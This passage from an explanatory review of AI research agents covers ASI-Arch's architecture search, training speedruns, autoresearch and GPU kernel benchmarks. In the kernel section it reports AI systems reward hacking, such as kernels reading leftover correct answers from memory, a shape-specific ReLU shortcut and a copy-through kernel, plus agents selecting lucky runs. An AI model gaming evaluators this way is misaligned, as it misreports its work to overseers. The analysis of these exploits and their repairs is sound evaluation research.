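One benchmark can thus move the ranking by as much as the claimed discovery. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) tested for this instability directly by training 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight random seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even when the data came in the same order. If the seed alone gives one model's average a standard error of half a point, the gap between the average of five new designs and a single DeltaNet run has a standard error of 0.5 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 0.55 points, which is nearly as large as the measured gap of 0.56.

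Two measures were relatively stable in the seed experiment: perplexity on Wikipedia text, and the score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a short passage. All five AI designs have lower perplexity than all three human ones, although HierGateNet's advantage over Mamba2 is only 0.01. On HellaSwag, all five beat DeltaNet, by an average of one point, but none beats Mamba2. These results suggest that the AI designs are a real improvement on DeltaNet, but the evidence that they improve on the best human design is much weaker.

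The AI designs lead DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search and by 0.29 on the new ones. Selection bias would produce such a drop, but this one is weak evidence of bias because it comes mostly from one small benchmark, QA4MRE. Every QA4MRE score is a multiple of 1/120, which suggests a test of 120 questions. DeltaNet got 48 of them right and the AI designs got 46 or 47. Without QA4MRE, the lead on the new benchmarks would be 0.61 points, close to the lead on the search benchmarks.

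The models' training length is uncertain. The current version of the ASI-Arch paper gives 15 billion tokens, but Xu, Mi and colleagues give 100 billion for the same table. The perplexities fit the larger figure, since Gated DeltaNet's 16.84 is close to the 16.42 that its developers reported after 100 billion tokens.

The comparison also does not give the models equal computing budgets. The five designs train 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and use more memory, so training them on the same number of tokens takes more computing time. Part of the slowdown may come from the lack of optimised GPU code for the new designs. But speed is the reason for using linear attention, and a fairer test would let DeltaNet use the extra time to train on more data. In the 2025 version, the models may also have differed in size. Most designs in the search had between 400 and 600 million parameters, while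 the DeltaNet used for comparison had 340 million. The developers removed designs with excessive parameter counts before the last stage, but some difference could remain.

### What it means that three-quarters of proposals won

By the paper's count, 1,350 of 1,773 small designs (76%) beat DeltaNet. Chance alone would not normally produce so many, because a design with no real advantage has about a 50% chance of winning on loss and about a 50% chance on benchmarks, so it should win on both at most half the time. But DeltaNet's own run may have gone worse than usual by chance, and if all the comparisons used that one run, every design would have looked better as a result.

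More likely, DeltaNet is easy to improve at this size. The typical ASI-Arch design keeps DeltaNet's memory and adds convolutions, which mix each token with its neighbours, and gates, which control how much each path contributes. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested a much simpler change, adding "Canon layers", which are lightweight connections between neighbouring tokens, to several architectures. With these layers, an improved version of gated linear attention matched Gated DeltaNet and beat Mamba2 in models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Some of ASI-Arch's gain could therefore come from giving DeltaNet more ways to combine nearby tokens, and the elaborate gating may add little.

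Beating the baseline is weak evidence of a skilled search here, as it was in the DARTS search space, where almost any random design performed well. Two better baselines would be DeltaNet with a plain convolution and a single gate added by hand, and the best of 1,773 independent designs from the same language model. The 2025 version did not test how much each part of the system contributed, and the system's developers gave cost as the reason.

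The 76% may be less exact than it looks, because Xu, Mi and colleagues describe the 1,350 only as candidates that the system generated over 1,773 rounds. They don't mention that these candidates had beaten anything.

### A straight line and a "scaling law"

The most ambitious claim in the 2025 version is that it established "the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery itself". The evidence is a nearly straight line on a graph of the total number of state-of-the-art designs against computing time. Liu, Nan and colleagues concluded that research progress can grow with computing power and no longer has to wait for human researchers.

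A process that learns nothing would produce the same graph. If every experiment has the same chance *p* of producing a design that passes, the expected total after *n* experiments is *pn*, a straight line. With 106 successes in 1,773 experiments, *p* is about 6%, or one success for every 17 attempts. The standard deviation of the final total is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), which is about 10, so the line would also look fairly smooth.

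If the agent had become better at finding designs that pass a fixed threshold, the line should have curved upwards. The constant slope shows that the system had not run out of passing designs, but some of those designs were closely related, and the graph counts each variation as a separate discovery. According to Xu, Mi and colleagues, 78% of the high-performing designs from the second half of the search built on designs found before round 900.

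The scaling laws that AI companies rely on predict how good a model will be with a given amount of computing power. The ASI-Arch graph, which has no measure of quality on either axis, predicts that twice the computing power would produce about twice as many designs of the same standard. The extra designs may be of no use to a research group that wants one better architecture.

Other graphs in the paper measure quality and show the top 50 designs improving in both loss and benchmark score as the search continued. But any search that keeps its best results will show some improvement, so this is evidence that feedback helped only if the designs improved faster than they would have with the same number of independent proposals.

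### Where the ideas came from

Liu, Nan and colleagues also investigated whether the designs were new. They had a language model read the stated motivation for every design and identify the components that the design changed. This gave about 5,000 instances, which the researchers sorted by hand into 40 groups. A language model then traced each component to the most likely of three sources: the store of papers, the system's analysis of earlier experiments, or an original idea.

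| Source of components | State-of-the-art designs | All other designs |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 48.6% | 51.9% |
| Earlier experiments | 44.8% | 37.7% |
| Original ideas | 6.6% | 10.4% |

Only one in 15 components in the best designs was original by this measure, a smaller share than in the designs that failed. The successful designs also used a narrower range of components, and gating and convolution were especially common. The names follow the same pattern, with 91 of 101 successful designs in the 2025 version using some form of "gate", "fuse" or "route".

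The developers interpreted the 44.8% more favourably, arguing that breakthroughs require the system to learn from its own experiments and not just reuse human knowledge. The figures support a modest version of this, since the best designs drew more on experience than the others did. But the earlier experiments included many published techniques, so a gate that entered the search from a paper and reappeared in a later design because it had worked could count as "experience".

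The labels may understate the share of original ideas, because a model can usually find some published precedent for a component. They may also overstate it, because an idea absent from the 100 papers in the store could be well known elsewhere. The percentages also don't measure whether the combinations of components were new, and a good combination can itself be an invention.

FusionGatedFIRNet, the best of the final five, illustrates the mixture. Many of the other designs use a softmax to divide a token's information between local and long-range paths. A softmax makes the shares add up to one, so strengthening one path weakens the rest. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each path an independent gate, so several can be fully open at once. It also adds an adjustable retention factor to DeltaNet's memory, much like the forgetting in Gated DeltaNet, except that Gated DeltaNet sets a new factor for each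 token. Each part has a clear precedent, and the arrangement appears to work. The design is a competent recombination, but it doesn't look surprising in the way Move 37 was.

### The case for a real improvement

The evidence for ASI-Arch is stronger than its headline claims might suggest. The five finalists had to perform well at three sizes, and a design whose first score was entirely luck would be unlikely to stay ahead in two new training runs. The accuracy lead over DeltaNet on the benchmarks used in the search persisted in both runs, though it shrank from 1.77 points at 340 million parameters to 0.77 at 1.3 billion.

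The loss figures are more convincing than the benchmarks. A model makes a prediction at every token, so its loss averages over far more cases than the score on a test with a few hundred questions. At 340 million parameters, DeltaNet finished with a training loss of 3.51 and Gated DeltaNet with 3.48, while the 101 successful designs compared above all finished below 3.47. Many of these designs share components, so they are not 101 independent confirmations. Still, such a consistent advantage is hard to explain by noise alone, and the perplexities at 1.3 billion parameters also show an advantage.

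Loss can also fall without any gain in ability if faulty code lets a network see the token it is supposed to predict. ASI-Arch automatically discards designs whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, but a small leak could lower the loss by less than that. The developers therefore also ran a causality test to check that later tokens cannot affect earlier predictions. This rules out the most obvious evaluator exploit for the designs that passed.

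The developers also reported two reruns, and gains when they applied the designs to Mamba2, GLA and HGRN2, three other efficient architectures. These gains suggest that the added parts do more than repair a weakness specific to DeltaNet, which fits the finding that Canon layers help many kinds of model. The team released the code, so anyone can inspect the framework and the designs. However, the team's own reruns do not replace an outside test, and no independent replication of ASI-Arch appears to have been published.

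### What the same team did next

In March 2026, Xu, Mi and colleagues presented ASI-Evolve, a version of the system that also works on training data and learning algorithms. Its architecture results are the same as ASI-Arch's, including the 1,773 rounds and the table for the final five designs, so they do not count as a second success.

In the new data experiment, the agent wrote rules for cleaning a large collection of academic text, for example by removing leftover web code and duplicates. Models with 3 billion parameters then trained on 500 billion tokens of either the original or the cleaned text. Average accuracy on 18 benchmarks was 40.17% with the original text and 44.13% with the cleaned text, a much larger gain than any from the architectures. Four benchmarks account for 88% of the gain: the general-knowledge test MMLU, the common-sense test CSQA and two medical exams. The average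 gain on the other 14 was 0.6 points.

On all four of those tests, the model trained on the original text scored close to chance. Its MMLU score, for example, was 27.49%, and guessing among four answers would get 25%. Training on the cleaned text raised this to 46.13%. The model may have learned more facts, or it may have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, which let it show knowledge it already had. Both would be useful, but only the first would mean that the cleaned text had taught it more about medicine or science.

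In a third experiment, the agent modified GRPO, a standard method for training language models by rewarding good answers. After 300 rounds, ten variants beat GRPO in a small model, and three of them also beat it in a larger one. The best score on AMC32, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 67.5% to 80%. All the published scores on that test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that it has 40 problems and that the gain is five more correct answers. The agent's variants also did better on other mathematics tests, which makes a real improvement more plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

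The team also tested parts of the system separately, using a geometry puzzle instead of architecture design. The puzzle was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The team ran each version of the system three times. Removing the store of papers slowed the start of the search, and removing the Analyzer led to a long plateau. The results support the idea behind both modules, but the puzzle gives an exact score within moments, whereas an architecture search has to learn from slow and noisy training runs.

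### A more careful search for the same kind of design

In October 2026 another group, Liu, An and colleagues, searched for linear-attention designs using several controls that ASI-Arch lacked (*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*). They gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds and let them take turns proposing experiments. They started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a 2026 design that controls erasing and writing separately. Every design got the same amount of training computation, so designs that needed more computation per token trained on fewer tokens. A design also had to train in less than 1.2 times the baseline's time, a test that the slowest of ASI-Arch's five finalists would have failed.

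The team tested 63 designs with 150 million parameters and chose one, Context-First DeltaNet, to train at 1.3 billion. At that size, it beat Gated DeltaNet-2 on all the main measures. Its average accuracy on common-sense questions, for example, was 54.53%, compared with 52.65% for Gated DeltaNet-2. But two other human designs, the older Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, scored 53.73% and 53.90% on the same questions, so the lead over the best human design was 0.63 points.

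Despite the controls, the search scores overstated the winner's lead over the baseline. During the search, the winner scored 21 points higher at finding facts planted in a long text. That test took a shortcut by checking whether the model would predict the right words when given the correct answer up to that point. When the models had to write out the answers themselves, the lead was 4 points, and at 1.3 billion parameters it was 0.4 points.

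Liu, An and colleagues also examined what made the search work. The full team reached a best search score of 1.04, compared with 0.54 for a team without the scientific backgrounds and 0.76 for one whose members took equal turns. Each figure comes from a single search, so a lucky find could explain part of the differences.

The winning design, like ASI-Arch's, grew out of published work. It adds a vector to the baseline's matrix memory, an idea with a precedent in earlier research, and this vector supplies the same context for every query. One agent had tried correcting the matrix before the vector, which improved word prediction but worsened retrieval. Another agent reversed the order, so the vector reduces the error first and the matrix learns only what remains.

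## Races to train a small language model

ASI-Arch's fitness score combined loss, benchmarks and a judge's opinion. Many tests of research agents now use a simpler contest. Every competitor gets the same dataset, machine and working script for training a small language model, and tries to improve the script. The score is a single number, either the time the model takes to reach a target loss or its loss after a fixed time, depending on the race.

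Validation loss measures how well a model predicts text it did not train on. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, the loss at that step is −ln *p*, and the validation loss is the average over all the steps. The best-known race has a target of 3.28. At that loss, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens (e³·²⁸ ≈ 27).

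This loss is only comparable between models that split text into tokens in the same way, because longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions. Bits per byte solves the problem by dividing by the length of the text itself:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ *p*(token) / number of bytes in the text

A loss of 3.28 is 4.73 bits per token. If tokens average 4.5 bytes, that makes 1.05 bits per byte.

Each run in these races takes only minutes, and the results need no judge because anyone with the same hardware can check them. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) also argue that a benchmark should reward something researchers want, so that a record score is itself a step forward for the field. Faster training meets that standard better than a high mark on questions with known answers.

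The format leaves out a large part of research, however, because someone else has already chosen the problem and the measure of success. Low loss on web text does not show that a model can follow instructions or reason well. The scores also share the weaknesses of other short runs on small models, and the winning changes may suit only one type of chip.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors race to train a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28, using eight H100 GPUs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the speedrun's history in April. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

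The review used Claude Code to help classify each record by the source of its main idea. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the speedrun another 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors roughly equal the total speedup. One of the inventions was Muon, an optimizer (the rule for updating a model's weights during training). Developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

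Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR judged all four contributions fairly shallow, but no shallower than a typical recent human record. It is unclear how closely people directed the agents, or how many attempts failed before each success.

### Asking agents to repeat the records

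*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests agents against known human improvements by turning the speedrun's early records into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent starts with the script for one record and must match the speed of the next. The agent may also get hints that explain the change in pseudocode, in words, or in a short paper.

The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

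(old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

If people cut the time from 200 seconds to 180 and the agent reaches 190, it scores 50%.

Without hints, every combination of model and search method recovered less than 20% on average. With pseudocode, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40%, and its best average with all three hints was 46%. So the agents struggled to implement improvements as well as to think of them. When the agent had only one type of hint, taking the best of many separate attempts generally worked as well as more elaborate searches, or better.

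In a harder version, o3-mini had to build on its own earlier scripts instead of starting each task from a human record. Even with all the hints, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. Each time it fell short, it started the next task from a script worse than the human record.

### Newer agents

Those 2025 models are now far behind the leading ones, but agents still found the speedrun difficult in 2026. *NanoGPT-Bench*, from the company Intology, gives agents a fixed computing budget and measures how much of five months of human progress they recover. In May, *AI Benchmark Digest* listed the best result as 9.3%, by Claude Opus 4.6 (Doroshenko, 2026). The agents used most of their computing to tune hyperparameters, the settings that control training, and rarely tried new algorithms.

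Agents with a much larger budget beat the human record on one track of the speedrun. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on a track where competitors can change the optimizer, its settings and the model's initial weights, but not the architecture or data. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, Opus needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents but sometimes to restart them or enforce the rules.

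In July, METR tried to measure such gains in money. It used an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people would achieve a larger improvement than an agent for the same money. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours and costs roughly $2,500 in labour. METR then spent more than $10,000 on agent runs starting from record 78, which had a training time of about 86 seconds.

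GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress, but they had selected lucky runs, and the gains vanished when METR retested their final scripts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, with expenditure horizons of up to about $3,000. METR estimates that spending that much on human work would yield an improvement of only about 1.2%. The cost of human work is very uncertain, and the agents probably spent money on unnecessary experiments. Still, the newer models' ability to improve a heavily optimised program is a clear advance over the older ones.

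### Discovery or recall

The speedrun's scripts are public, and so are most of the papers behind them. An agent that proposes a record-breaking change may have worked it out or may have seen it in training. An agent that starts from the latest record has no later record to copy, but it may still know the relevant papers. The latest record may also include work by other agents, which leaves fewer easy gains. Comparing when an idea was first published with the cutoff date of the model's training data can help show whether the agent had seen it, but cannot prove that the idea was original.

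High scores are harder to interpret than low ones because a model may be recalling answers it has already seen. The models in the 2025 benchmark could have seen some of the answers, yet they still scored below 20% without hints. Missing knowledge was not always the main problem. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software tool that may have been too new for the models to know. When Zhao, Magka and colleagues gave the agents an explanation of the tool with examples, the agents' scores fell slightly.

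Agents can also look things up as they work. After people restarted Opus, it found a variant of Muon called Contra-Muon in a public proposal, and its record on the optimizer track relied on that variant. Prime Intellect also ran a test that allowed only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The novelty requirement is stricter than the rule people face, since most human records also reuse known techniques. But the result suggests that the agents' success came from combining and tuning other people's ideas.

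### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small public program that lets an agent run a race by itself. A person writes the instructions, and the agent edits a single file, train.py, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes on one GPU. The program keeps the edit if bits per byte fall and otherwise restores the previous version.

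The agent can change almost anything about how the model learns, including the model's size. A task description in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) prohibits changes to the data, the tokeniser, the evaluation code and the time limit. These rules block the easiest ways to cheat. However, the agent sees the validation score after every experiment, so that score guides its search and is not a held-out test.

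In one overnight run, Karpathy's agent lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, or 2.8%. Some of the individual improvements it found were less reliable than the total. A short learning-rate warm-up and a particular random seed had seemed to help in an earlier session but did nothing in this one, so their earlier gains were probably due to selection bias.

*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that some changes found with a 12-layer model also worked with 24 layers, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is an 11% reduction in a measure people care about, but one successful step up in size does not show that the changes would help a frontier model.

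Fortune (2026) reported that some critics saw little new in autoresearch. Programs have tuned training settings automatically for many years, so the question is whether a language model does it better.

### Random search and a better baseline

*AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes an agent that learns from its experiments through reinforcement learning. It reports scores of 2.847 bits per byte for the human script, 2.791 for random search and 2.681 for the agent. Random search therefore achieved about a third of the agent's improvement over the human script (0.056 of 0.166).

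The absolute figures do not fit the public program, which starts at about 0.998. The paper describes a larger model and a different tokeniser, but these differences are unlikely to make the score almost three times as high. The figures look more like loss per token, since models of this kind with a loss around 2.6 score about 0.93 bits per byte. The one-third figure is not safe to rely on either, because the paper has other problems. Its reward formula has the wrong sign, so it would penalise improvement. It claims to have fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights Anthropic has not released, and it lists "Claude AI" as an author affiliated with DeepMind.

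Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave every method 24 hours of training time on one GPU and repeated each search with three seeds. Random search and TPE, a standard tuning method from 2011, could adjust only 14 settings within ranges chosen by people, while the language model could rewrite the training code.

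| Method | Average best bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Starting script | 0.991 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| Centaur, a tuning method combined with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

Random search achieved about a quarter of Opus's gain, even though more than half its trials ran out of memory. TPE effectively tied with Opus, since the difference between them was far smaller than the variation between seeds. The comparison did not count the cost of running Opus. The best result came from Centaur, in which the language model made 30% of the proposals and an ordinary tuning algorithm made the rest.

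Language models have a bigger advantage when the goal rewards structural changes. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adapted autoresearch to nine other goals, such as using the fewest parameters or the least memory while keeping bits per byte below 1.05. Six agent systems using Claude Opus 5 found models that met this limit with 13 to 18 million parameters, whereas the smallest model TPE found had 26 million. TPE came last overall because it could only adjust existing settings, while the agents could, for example, reuse the same layer several times.

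How the agents were organised mattered less than the designers might have hoped. A simple system that tried one change at a time and kept what worked came second overall with both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ahead of several more complicated ones. It also cut the memory needed per user request from 33,790 kibibytes to 1. One kibibyte cannot hold much of a long text, so the quality limit probably requires little long-range memory. A race with a single loss threshold can reward a model that would be of little use in practice.

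### A speed-up at two sizes

ASI-Arch tested its designs at three sizes, but most races use only one. Research on optimizers shows why that matters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested ten alternatives to AdamW, the standard optimizer. Several were supposed to make training twice as fast, but much of the claimed gain came from weak baselines. In one widely copied recipe, changing only AdamW's learning rate could make training almost twice as fast.

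After careful tuning, no alternative optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones were 1.4 times as fast for models with 130 million parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the faster training no longer improved average benchmark scores, which were 67.15% for AdamW and 66.98% for Muon.

Wen and colleagues calculate an optimizer's speed-up over AdamW by estimating how much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, then dividing by the amount the optimizer used. In a simplified example with invented numbers, AdamW's loss for a small model is 3.0 + 1/√*D*, where *D* is the number of training tokens in billions. After 4 billion tokens, AdamW's loss is 3.50 and a new optimizer's is 3.42. AdamW would need 1/0.42² = 5.67 billion tokens to reach 3.42, so the speed-up is 5.67/4, or 1.42.

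For a larger model, let AdamW's loss be 2.5 + 1/√*D*. After 25 billion tokens, AdamW reaches 2.70 and the new optimizer reaches 2.69. AdamW would need 1/0.19² = 27.7 billion tokens to match that loss, so the speed-up is 27.7/25 = 1.11. The new optimizer saves 29% of the training data at the small size and 10% at the large one. An error of 0.003 in its large-model loss would change the second speed-up to 1.07 or 1.14, so small tuning mistakes can greatly affect the conclusion.

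Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) think such mistakes explain the shrinking gains. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, they worked out how the learning rate and another setting, weight decay, should change as a model grows. With these rules, Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. The two studies used different data and training lengths, so it remains unclear whether Muon's advantage shrinks. According to both, a fair test has to retune both the new method and the old one at each size.

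The same problem affects research agents. An agent that improves a small model may have found a better algorithm, or just settings that suit that model. To help tell these apart, Chen, Ge and colleagues gave a new search the ideas from their ten-minute races and trained the resulting model for an hour. It reached 0.9112 bits per byte, against 0.9295 for a reference model of nearly the same size. The ideas therefore still helped with longer training, but the experiment did not test them on a larger model.

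### Gains that grow

Small races can also undervalue an idea. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of language model. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A race to the easier target would have shown less than a third of the advantage the Transformer had at the harder one.

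Most of the other improvements tested, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, each saved less than half the computation and helped about equally at every size tested. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from the changes that turn an LSTM into a modern Transformer predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold saving. Adding up the gains from an agent's successful edits without testing the edits together can exaggerate progress in the same way.

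Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets. They estimated that 88% of the efficiency gain they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, two changes whose benefits grow with size. The largest models they trained had only 29 million parameters, so the exact share is uncertain. But if the pattern holds, the most valuable ideas may be the hardest to identify in a five-minute race.

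*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another possible reason for the pattern: researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building larger models at the time. Different incentives might have produced different algorithms. Research agents that spend most of their time on small races could then become very good at improving small models, without a similar gain at the frontier.

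## GPU code written by AI: faulty and exact evaluators

A speedrun scores a whole training script, but research agents can also work on a single GPU kernel, the code for one operation such as multiplying two matrices. Training a language model runs the same kernels repeatedly, so a faster kernel makes every later model that uses it cheaper to train.

A program can also score a kernel without a judge or a long training run, by comparing its output with that of trusted code and timing both. But a kernel has to be right on every input, and a test tries only a few. The timer can also measure the wrong work.

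### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that rewrites neural-network operations as kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. The original operations were written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which several language models propose four kernels at a time. The system tests them and shows the models up to five correct ones, ordered from slowest to fastest, before the next round.

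The system worked on KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark of 250 PyTorch tasks that range from single operations to entire networks. On 186 tasks it produced a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's own code, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. The announcement emphasized much larger speed-ups, and the newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted a claim of "as high as 10—100x" for common operations.

Sakana also released about 30,000 kernels, so outsiders could run them. The Twitter user main_horse did, and found that a memory fault in the evaluation code had let some kernels pass without a proper check of their answers. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common exploit of this type. The trusted code runs first and leaves its answer in the GPU's memory. The new kernel does nothing, but the test reads its output from the same place and finds the correct answer.

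In its first correction, Sakana said this had happened in a small percentage of cases. By 24 February the company had also found exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that it apologised and promised to revise its results.

### What the tests measured by mistake

Kernel benchmarks have had faults in almost every part of the measurement.

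| Part of the test | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | The kernel does its work in a second queue that the timer ignores | Wait for every queue to finish before stopping the clock |
| Task size | The task is so short that the timer mostly records the cost of starting a kernel | Use larger inputs |
| Output check | The trusted answer is still in the memory that the test reads | Clear the memory or use a separate area |
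| Baseline | The PyTorch code does unnecessary work or uses a slow setting | Compare with code that a competent user would run |
| Inputs | Every test uses the same shape and a narrow range of values | Vary both, and hide the test inputs from the agent |

A task's small size alone could make its result meaningless. One of the original tasks took 0.013 milliseconds, and the Stanford lab enlarged it until it took about 7 milliseconds.

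In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Sakana's Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of the system on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded nearly 90 tasks they considered compromised.

Some of that drop came from excluding kernels that didn't cheat. One excluded task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch version multiplied out all the zeros. The new kernel scaled each row by one number, which is correct and was 51 times as fast, but a programmer could have made the same change in PyTorch. Another task accidentally applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, to lists containing a single number. The answer is always 1, so the kernel met the specification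 by writing in the 1, and ran 124 times as fast.

The bad tasks also weakened conclusions about how the system worked. The original report tested "crossover", in which a model combines ideas from different kernels, on six tasks. The most impressive result was a speed-up of 4.41 times on a triangular-matrix task, compared with 0.49 times without crossover. That task and three of the other five later appeared on the list of compromised tasks.

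The new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input shapes and starting weights and times it in more than one way. Unlike the first system, it also includes the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust a model's weights. On these tasks, the best forward kernels were about 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, but the gains on backward kernels were smaller. This limits how much such kernels can reduce the cost of training the next model, because the backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

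Even after the correctness test was repaired, some of the new kernels were overfitted to the input shapes used in the search. Two simple ones lost speed on other shapes, while a kernel for a larger block of an image network kept its speed advantage.

### Stronger models and the same shortcuts

Both the models and the tests have improved greatly since then. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked each of seven models for five kernels per task and kept its fastest correct one. Under the usual rules, kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, ran on average 1.43 times as fast as the PyTorch code they were meant to replace, but under stricter rules they ran only 0.88 times as fast.

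Most of the difference came from the baseline. Recent Nvidia GPUs have special circuits for multiplying matrices, and one line of PyTorch turns them on for ordinary 32-bit numbers, with little loss of accuracy. The original benchmark left them off. On chains of operations, turning them on cut GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and hidden correctness tests then cut it to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests had a larger effect, cutting the speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17, and the baseline change then cut it to 0.90.

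One of GPT-5.5's exploits shows why the choice of hidden inputs matters. The task was ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive, so the kernel returned them unchanged and appeared to be 374 times as fast. It took this shortcut only when the input had the exact shape used in the test, and ran correct code otherwise. Testing other shapes would therefore have missed the exploit. Zhang and colleagues exposed it by keeping the shape and multiplying the values by −1.

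These results may understate the models' ability to write fast kernels. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the special circuits by default, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch on chains of operations. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a research agent can test a kernel and try again.

Feedback also gives an agent more chances to find exploits. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) report that Nvidia ran an agent on 235 kernel tasks taken from real AI models and flagged 14.5% of its submissions for reward hacking. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of hack that appeared when developers rewarded a model for fast kernels. In one, the model called the original PyTorch operation and passed the answer through a custom kernel that only copied it.

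A GPU's maximum speed sets a minimum time for a calculation, which can be used to check the speed an agent reports. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices by the standard method takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. An H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. The Stanford lab recommends this calculation as a quick test, since any faster result must be wrong or come from doing less work. The test cannot catch an exploit that produces a believable speed-up.

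Lin and colleagues built their score around the same idea. A kernel gets 0.5 for matching a reference kernel and 1 for reaching the hardware limit. Their agent's median score was 0.732. Unlike a ratio to PyTorch, this score shows how much room for improvement remains.

### AlphaEvolve and a check that covers every input

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It uses a loop much like Sakana's, and the user usually supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The best-known result in the original paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), was in a field where the evaluator can be exact.

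The schoolbook method multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices with 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method twice, first to blocks and then within them, multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

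To see how anyone can be sure, number the 16 entries of the first matrix *a*₁ to *a*₁₆, those of the second *b*₁ to *b*₁₆, and those of the answer *c*₁ to *c*₁₆. Each of the 48 multiplications has the form

*m*ᵣ = (Σᵢ *u*ᵣᵢ *a*ᵢ) × (Σⱼ *v*ᵣⱼ *b*ⱼ)

and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products, *c*ₖ = Σᵣ *w*ᵣₖ *m*ᵣ. The method is correct for every pair of matrices if, for all *i*, *j* and *k*,

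Σᵣ *u*ᵣᵢ *v*ᵣⱼ *w*ᵣₖ = 1 if *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ belongs in *c*ₖ, and 0 if it does not.

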